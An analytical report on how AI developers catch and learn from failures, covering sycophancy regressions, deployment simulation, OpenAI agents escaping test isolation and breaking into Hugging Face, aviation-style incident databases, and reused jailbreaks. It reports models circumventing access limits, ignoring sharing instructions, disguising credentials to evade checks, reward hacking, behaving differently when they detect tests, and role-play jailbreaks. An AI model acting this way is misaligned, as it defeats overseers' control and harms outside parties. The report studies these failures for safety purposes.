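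Pulipaka and colleagues caused a regression of this kind by changing a system prompt to make models prioritise accuracy. They scored 390 conversations for sycophancy and 110 for whether the model ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings. The counts below for Gemini 3.8 Flash are calculated from their percentages.

| | Failures with the standard prompt | Failures with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
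| Sycophancy (390 conversations) | 251 | 29 |
| Ignoring or misrepresenting feelings (110 conversations) | 6 | 46 |
| Total (500 conversations) | 257 | 75 |

The total fell by 71 percent, but at least 40 of the 110 conversations about feelings went from passing to failing. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed the new failures. The rise in failures is too big to be chance, since repeating these tests with the same prompt changed the failure rate by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 36 here.

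The researchers then wrote a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. With it, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9 percent, and at most two of the 110 conversations about feelings failed. They had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Conversely, training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

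The best-known study of regressions in chatbots shows how easily researchers can mismeasure them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would score far lower on such a test, even if it was no worse at telling the two apart. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and found a smaller drop, from 84 to 51 percent.

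They also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this did not show a loss of ability, but a company's software that ran GPT-4's replies automatically would still have stopped working.

Developers can catch many regressions by keeping a list of cases that work and running the old and new versions on it. Because chatbots' answers vary, developers should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. The list should include previous failures, including old jailbreaks, because a new version can be less resistant to those jailbreaks than the old one.

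### Models that change during use

Developers can compare old and new versions of a model only if those versions stay fixed. OpenAI could undo its April update in a day because it still had the previous model. In continual learning, however, a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. A chatbot's memory, by contrast, stores text for the model to look up and doesn't change the parameters. Developers can delete a harmful entry from a memory, but they have no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from the parameters.

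The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. Evaluators test the assistant and write a report. After its release, its parameters change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so six months later the report no longer describes the model in use.

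The change could undo safety training, because refusals share parameters with the model's other tasks and neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Ordinary users could cause this without meaning to. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying users, it will learn to give in to objections, and it will also help the two people without a legitimate reason. The assistant could also learn about attacks from security researchers who discuss them legitimately, or start behaving more cautiously when a request looks like a test.

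These scenarios are hypothetical, and how quickly a test goes out of date depends on what changes. An assistant that adjusts a few parameters to match a team's coding style may stay close to the tested model for a long time. But the basic argument is sound, and it also applies to crash records from older driving software.

The Initiative suggests several remedies, none of which it considers fully developed:

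- Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the tested version before it needs new tests. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A limit on average performance would have missed the 40 broken conversations in the Gemini example.
- Developers could log what a model learns during use, which would help them trace a failure but not prevent it.
- They could keep the parts of a model that govern safety fixed and let only other parts learn. This requires being able to separate them.
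- Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring. If the model also learns from the tests, however, it may get better at passing them without becoming safer.
- Researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Current methods mostly describe models that stay still.

A developer could keep tests out of the training data by running them on a frozen copy of the model, but frequent updates would require a lot of testing. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 on a single question takes 3,000 answers, so if the parameters changed every two hours, testing each version would take 36,000 answers a day.

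In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not reached the most capable models at scale, and its author expected this to remain true for some time. Developers still release the leading chatbots in separate versions. Narrower products have come closer to continual learning. Companies have long retrained recommendation and advertising systems frequently on users' clicks. In September 2025 the developers of the code editor Cursor reported that they were training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted and releasing new versions several times a day. Each version is still a fixed model that they could test or restore, but none stays in use long enough for a lengthy evaluation.

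## Using one release to make the next one safer

Because developers still release most chatbots in separate versions, they can use conversations with one version to test the next. OpenAI has tried this with ordinary chats, and its forecasts of the next version's behavior were good enough to be useful. Its record with agents in 2026 is more mixed. It learned from several failures but applied some of the lessons too narrowly or too late to prevent the next failure.

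### Replaying old conversations

Developers often test a new model on prompts they have chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. Such prompts show whether the model can fail, but not how often it will fail with ordinary users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a way to estimate that frequency, which the company calls Deployment Simulation:

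1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes a new reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model checks each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
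5. If OpenAI releases the candidate, it checks real replies in the same way and compares the two rates.

Suppose that 12 in 100,000 new replies claim to have used a tool that the model did not use. If the released model does this 18 times in 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In general:

error factor = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

The method makes a claim about learning from use that OpenAI can check afterwards, which its 2022 post on GPT-3 did not.

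The sample in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers only part of what people do with the models. It contains ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the models through the API. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns made little difference to the forecasts.

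### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tools. Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors could be roughly ten times that.

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI uses when deciding whether to launch a model. The prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour covered by the prompts rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of these cases. The hard prompts did so in seven, about what guessing would achieve.

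The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate than a simpler forecast was. The hard prompts cover only 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Simpler forecast | All kinds | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on hard prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Same rate as the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

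On the measure that Williams and colleagues chose in advance, the simulation was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It did better on the behaviours that changed most, which matter most for a launch decision, but a developer only learns which behaviours those are after the release. Before the release, a forecast of a large increase could be a real warning or an error in the simulation, and OpenAI admits that occasional large errors make such warnings harder to trust.

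The description of the forecasts as "registered in advance" also needs some qualification. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts were better on average than those from the hard prompts, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts at first did clearly better (p = 0.006). The evidence weakened (p = 0.047) when the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and they write that the corrected result should not count as confirmation. The simulation probably beats the hard prompts, but the evidence comes from one company's test of its own method.

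The audit in step 3 would also have caught one new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way the developer did not intend. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They ran the audit after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is unclear how well the audit would find something rarer.

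Calculator hacking was also the behavior the simulation predicted worst. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as tools that responded differently. These surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched the real ones perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

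This is encouraging, because it is easier for a company to make its simulation more realistic than to predict how people will use a new model. But the GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, and a model with new abilities could change people's requests much more.

In the study, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between that model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during that time may explain some of this variation. A developer who compared one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for progress.

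### Tests that models don't recognise

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations as tests, many of them from people who were trying out the model or doing school assignments. It also labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and between 98.9 and 100 percent of conventional tests as tests. It recognised the conventional tests largely by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

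A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider it while working, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it replies. An explicit statement that the model was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) appeared in 1.2 and 26.8 percent of samples from two groups of misbehaviour tests, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Broader reasoning about oversight appeared in 62 to 76 percent of the test samples, but in only 0.12 percent of real conversations. Such reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's decision in the tests, as far as another model could judge.

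A model may therefore behave well in a conventional test partly because it recognises the test. The simulation largely avoids this problem, but its grading model often relies on the candidate's written reasoning to detect deception. A future model might leave out the important steps or learn to disguise them.

### Outsiders, rare failures and tools

Only developers have private conversations to replay, so outsiders need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle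 a dispute with a developer. WildChat might also work less well for other companies' models, since its conversations came from OpenAI's.

The method can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. The study averaged about 325,000 conversations per release, so something that rare would turn up only once or twice. A sample of a million messages would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, but a service handling a billion messages a day would still produce that failure 100 times daily. OpenAI therefore still uses experts and deliberately difficult tests to look for rare but serious failures. These also help with new attacks, which old conversations do not contain.

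Agents are harder to simulate because their next step can depend on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original session. A developer can't let an unreleased model use the real ones, because it might cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools instead. They gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

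They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A version of GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated endings of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time against a basic imitation and 49.5 percent of the time against the full version, where guessing would give 50 percent. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. This is a good test of the simulated tools, but not of how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown.

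*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank also uses simulations to screen its customer-service agents before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated sessions takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank sensibly replaces every tool that could change something with an imitation, but this leaves the agents' effects on real systems untested. The most serious failures of OpenAI's agents in 2026 were things they did to real systems.

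### A model that kept trying

In spring 2026, an OpenAI model that can work alone for very long periods disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Some employees then used it under supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before internal deployment had missed.

Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once spent an hour getting past the limits on its internet access, then posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and built on them. Another time, the model disguised a login credential to get past an automated check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

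OpenAI's safeguards had checked one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence can seem acceptable. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

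This is one of the clearest public accounts of a developer finding a failure in use, pausing, repairing and testing again. OpenAI gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how much safer the model became. "Considerably more" could mean nine cases instead of three, or 90 instead of 60. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor interrupted harmless work, which matters because a monitor that paused every session would catch all misbehaviour. It does admit that the first version was deliberately cautious and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

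OpenAI also reported no control group for the replay. It chose situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the model would probably have behaved better in some of them the second time even if nothing had changed. Suppose the model misbehaves again in 12 of 20 replays and the new monitor catches 10. The old safeguards might have caught three of those 12, or eight. OpenAI would have to replay the same situations with the old safeguards to find out. Testing the monitor on failures that weren't used to build it would also help, because a monitor may work best on the cases it was built from.

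An outside check would be especially useful for the severity judgements. In one of the actions that the safeguards missed, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI counts this among the low-severity cases, but an independent reviewer might rate it as more severe.

OpenAI also writes that better results on the tests it built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. If it gave figures to support this, they would be good evidence that the lessons apply beyond the incidents they came from.

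### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this account, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. In August, it published a technical report on the break-in. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products and relied on keeping the agents isolated from the internet.

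The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials and several vulnerabilities to gain control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

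Flaws in the test contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned the model a reward. The rewards had reinforced behaviour that OpenAI did not want, just as user ratings had reinforced flattery in GPT-4o.

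OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to copy. It also had two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently assess the agents' behaviour.

### Could earlier lessons have prevented it?

The timeline combines the dates in OpenAI's publications with later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the internal software service |
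| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team sees some of the activity around this time |
| 16 June | OpenAI publishes Deployment Simulation |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the service fails, OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
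| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the test and finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 1 September | OpenAI gives its coming model, Astra, its highest rating for cybersecurity risk |
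| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses its most capable models until 1 October |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new safeguards for training, internal use and release |

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The delay also gave the behaviour time to develop, because the research model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

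The repair on 5 and 6 July was too narrow. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and stopped giving new agents a shared password. But it kept the service, and agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how important the message board was. On 20 July OpenAI cut the agents off from the service, which it later removed. Cutting them off two weeks earlier would have closed the route they used to reach Hugging Face.

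OpenAI had also learned from its long-running model to monitor whole sessions, and by 20 July employees had been using that model again for several weeks with such a monitor. But it had concentrated this monitoring on its employees' coding and its most advanced training runs, and had not extended it to every test in which agents used tools. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its own agents were involved until a week after the event.

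The technical report estimates that the monitoring OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but by then OpenAI had improved its detection methods with the incident in mind. The results from a safeguard OpenAI already had are more telling. Its coding product can use a second model to review risky actions, and when OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the sessions from the break-in, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI therefore had a tool that might have stopped the agents, but had not used it in the test.

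The break-in led to much broader changes than the earlier warnings had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It required stronger isolation from the internet, and it extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI added another requirement for Astra, which its *Path to Astra* describes as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

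Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the new response rules, the monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune also points out that a model's written reasoning, which the monitoring uses, does not always show its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

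The event of 20 September tested these changes. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the cause came more than 11 days after the agents regained access to the internet.

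So OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape, but had not fully prevented one. Stopping the task also took two and a half hours, longer than planned. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked such access at two independent layers. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety document before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run.

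OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In a response like the one in September, the system would shorten the final step of stopping the model, but not the time people need to decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out. It also replays employees' coding sessions before it allows a new model to be used internally, so the research on Deployment Simulation is now part of its routine checks.

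The timeline includes only three escapes, too few to show whether escapes are becoming rarer, and any that the monitoring missed would not appear in it. It does show that OpenAI's repairs became broader after an outside company was harmed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for similar problems after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests.

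All these lessons came from training, testing and internal use, before any public release. OpenAI wrote in July that its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That experience supports giving a few people supervised access first, but it is weaker evidence for early public release, since a small group of employees was enough to reveal the failures. The break-in also shows that a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because OpenAI's products had safeguards that the test lacked.

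### Why a better replay result can mislead

Replaying an incident with newer models is an obvious way to check whether a developer has learned from it, but the result is hard to interpret if the newer models are also better at recognising tests.

If an agent attacks an outside system during a test, and newer models attack less often when researchers replay the situation, the developer may have made the models safer. But if the newer models' outputs also refer more often to being tested, the models may be behaving well only because they detected the test, and might still attack in real use.

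Let a be the share of replays in which the model suspects a test. Then:

attack rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of the replays it suspects are tests and in 50 percent of the others. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of replays, its overall attack rate is 42 percent. If a newer model suspects a test in 80 percent of replays but otherwise behaves the same way, the rate falls to 18 percent. The newer model looks more than twice as safe, although it is just as likely to attack when it does not suspect a test.

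Researchers could test this explanation by telling the models that the situation is real. If the attack rate stayed the same, suspicion would be a less likely reason for the fall, although the models might not believe what they were told.

Comparing only the replays in which a model did not mention a test would only partly help, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the replays that raise no suspicion may differ in other ways. Researchers could also make the replay more realistic and see whether the attack rate rises as suspicion falls. The simulated tools that Williams and colleagues built for coding sessions might make this possible without putting a real system at risk, if they are as hard for newer models to tell from real tools as they were for GPT-5.4.

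## Whether lessons spread between organisations

In the cases so far, the company that fixed a failure was usually the one that had it. A lesson protects far more people if other companies learn it too. Commercial aviation is the standard example of an industry where this happens.

### How aviation shares its lessons

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The board is independent of the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its job is to find causes, not to decide legal liability. It publishes its findings, so any airline or manufacturer can read them. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or replace a part.

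The system also collects near misses. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations they report promptly. Near misses are much more common than accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that the nine largest US airlines had an average of 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. A record of accidents alone would have left out about 85 percent of these events.

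Flying has become much safer. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s, and the rate fell at all ten other large airlines with figures for both periods. But aircraft also improved greatly in those years, so shared lessons can't explain the whole decline.

Organisations also don't always act on lessons that others share. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

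### Do organisations learn from failure?

Haunschild and Sullivan studied learning at 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents in total from 1983 to 1997. For each additional recent accident or incident, an airline later had about 0.04 fewer per 100,000 departures, a small effect equal to about 1 percent of the average rate of 4.07.

The variety of causes mattered more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and calculated:

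variety = −(sum over categories of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of causes in a category. Three causes in three different categories score 1.10, while two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64. When the variety across an airline's recent events was one standard deviation higher, its later rate was 1.66 per 100,000 departures lower.

Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied failures make an airline look for deeper causes. One executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines. The airline might have blamed the pilot and the mechanics separately, but comparing the accidents showed that they had all been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

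Their results on repeated failures are less encouraging. Airlines that had already had many errors with a particular cause did not later have fewer errors with that cause, except among accidents with only one cause. Most serious accidents have more than one.

Airlines also differed in how much they seemed to learn from others. As the industry flew more miles, accident and incident rates fell at airlines with many types of aircraft, but not at those with few. Further analysis suggested this pattern came from the largest airlines, which may have more staff to study industry data and face more pressure from regulators. However, total miles also rise as technology and regulation improve, so the falling rates are only weak evidence that lessons spread between airlines.

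According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) analysed more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They retained an estimated 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, they would lose half of what they had learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they had learned from a success in about eight months.

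Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and NASA investigated only briefly. The next year the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. The investigation that followed involved more than 200 interviews and led to 29 recommendations.

An organisation can make near misses harder to ignore by requiring somebody to explain them. Cheng and Smith report in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* that the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space launches, records every abnormal reading from a launch and assigns an expert to find its cause. It adopted this practice largely because of a failed satellite launch in 1999.

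### A statistical mirage

Some of this apparent learning may be an artefact of the statistical method. Many studies count an organisation's past successes and failures and test whether the counts predict its next result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2016) shows that this method can produce strong evidence of learning even from random data.

If 1 percent of attempts fail at random, cutting a long record of attempts after each failure produces runs of successes that each end in a failure, except perhaps the last. Within a run, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. The risk then seems to drop right after the failure, and the method counts this drop as learning.

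The paper then examines more than 110,000 American liver transplants. The usual method showed strong learning in the transplant centres' real records, but it showed about twice as much when the deaths were random. A better method compares each transplant with the one just before it. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at that centre was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day (the normal risk is about 1.1 percent). The centres may still have learned something, but this result shows no sign of it.

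The paper lists the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar methods, though it does not claim to refute them. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes and looked back only three years, so their main results may be less vulnerable to the flaw. The flaw also tends to create the appearance of learning, so it is unlikely to explain their finding that airlines kept repeating errors.

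### Why lessons fade

Serious failures can start a cycle of caution and forgetting. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild and two other researchers studied how 146 drug companies changed after such failures between 1997 and 2004, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. After a serious drug error, a company ran larger clinical trials and published more about them. Then the press lost interest, the company felt safe because it had no new failures, and cutting costs or launching products came to seem more urgent.

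The same pattern could easily occur at an AI company, where a new model may be due within months. A written rule that a model must pass a test before launch is more likely to last when attitudes change than a general resolution to be careful.

### What AI incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor started, is modelled on aviation's shared record. Anyone can submit a report of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and editors review it. In March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident.

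Both depend heavily on the press, so they mostly contain events that journalists found surprising or controversial. Nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, and a few people have submitted hundreds each. A rising count could therefore mean more failures, more interest from journalists, or more submissions from a single volunteer.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that databases of single events also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. The two well-developed databases they drew on define an incident as one event, so nobody reports a decline that takes years.

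The biggest gap for a developer who wants to avoid the same failure is technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains what an investigator would need. Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. A newspaper would usually report only that the data leaked. An investigator would need the page, the agent's written reasoning, a log of its actions and its permissions. These would show whether the developer should filter web pages better, train the agent to ignore such instructions or give it less access.

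People can learn a lot from a single failure if it is investigated thoroughly, though most AI incidents are not. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian for the first time, and public investigators published detailed reports. A later study used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, some in the company's organisation and culture rather than its software.

### Who responds, and what changes

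Richards and colleagues also studied what happens after an incident. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, meaning official statements from a developer or an organisation using the system. Only five fitted that definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its 2016 launch. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

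Many other tagged reports contained only a comment to a journalist, often blaming somebody else. For example, when researchers found that Epic's sepsis model performed much worse than advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adjust it to their own practice.

The rest described what victims, parents, courts and politicians did. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of girls there. Nobody knew which developer's tool had made the images, but parents organised, the police investigated and people called for new laws. In Detroit, the police changed their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These responses may well prevent harm, but they change laws and rules of use more than they help the next developer build a safer system.

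Incidents did not seem more likely to draw a response when one company was clearly responsible. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. This is weak evidence, because the counts are small and depend on what the editors tagged.

### Have the databases prevented repeats?

No study appears to have shown that these databases reduced repeat incidents. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original mission, although they value it as a record of how society reacts. The best evidence of a benefit is modest. Students in one university course that used the database came to see AI harms as more urgent.

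In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude that collecting incidents does not by itself lead to learning. They describe incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages, and find no widely used system for recording near misses. They also find that the field has not agreed on whether a failure that happens again is a new incident or part of the old one, which means researchers can't yet count repeats consistently.

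Researchers would also need to know how often people use each kind of system, and to rule out better models as the reason for any fall in failures. A convincing study might compare failures that the database described in detail with similar ones that it missed, and check whether the described failures recurred less often per use.

### Old jailbreaks on a new model

Jailbreaks allow a more direct test of whether lessons spread, because anyone can try an old one on a new model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The security firm Kela soon got past its safeguards by telling it to play an evil confidant or a character without restrictions. OpenAI had already blocked both tricks in ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. Days later, the evil-confidant trick and an older one, in which the model plays the user's grandmother,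 both worked on a new Qwen model from Alibaba.

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then ran an automated jailbreaking program on R1 with 50 harmful requests, and R1 complied with all 50. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's o1 complied with 26 percent and the other models with 36 to 96 percent. Futurism reported that the American company Meta's Llama 3.1 was the model that complied with 96 percent. With only 50 requests, R1's true rate could be as low as about 94 percent, so the test can't show that R1 was worse than Llama.

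Kela's tricks were public, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could have tested for them. But OpenAI had not published everything it used to stop them, such as its training examples and filters, so knowledge of the attacks had spread further than knowledge of the defences. Llama's result suggests that priorities mattered too, because Meta had the experience and money to build better safeguards. A shared database would do little to help a company that doesn't want to spend time on the problem.

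DeepSeek's later record is not reassuring either. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes the safeguards of DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro model as brittle. One fixed piece of text could get the model to comply with many harmful requests.

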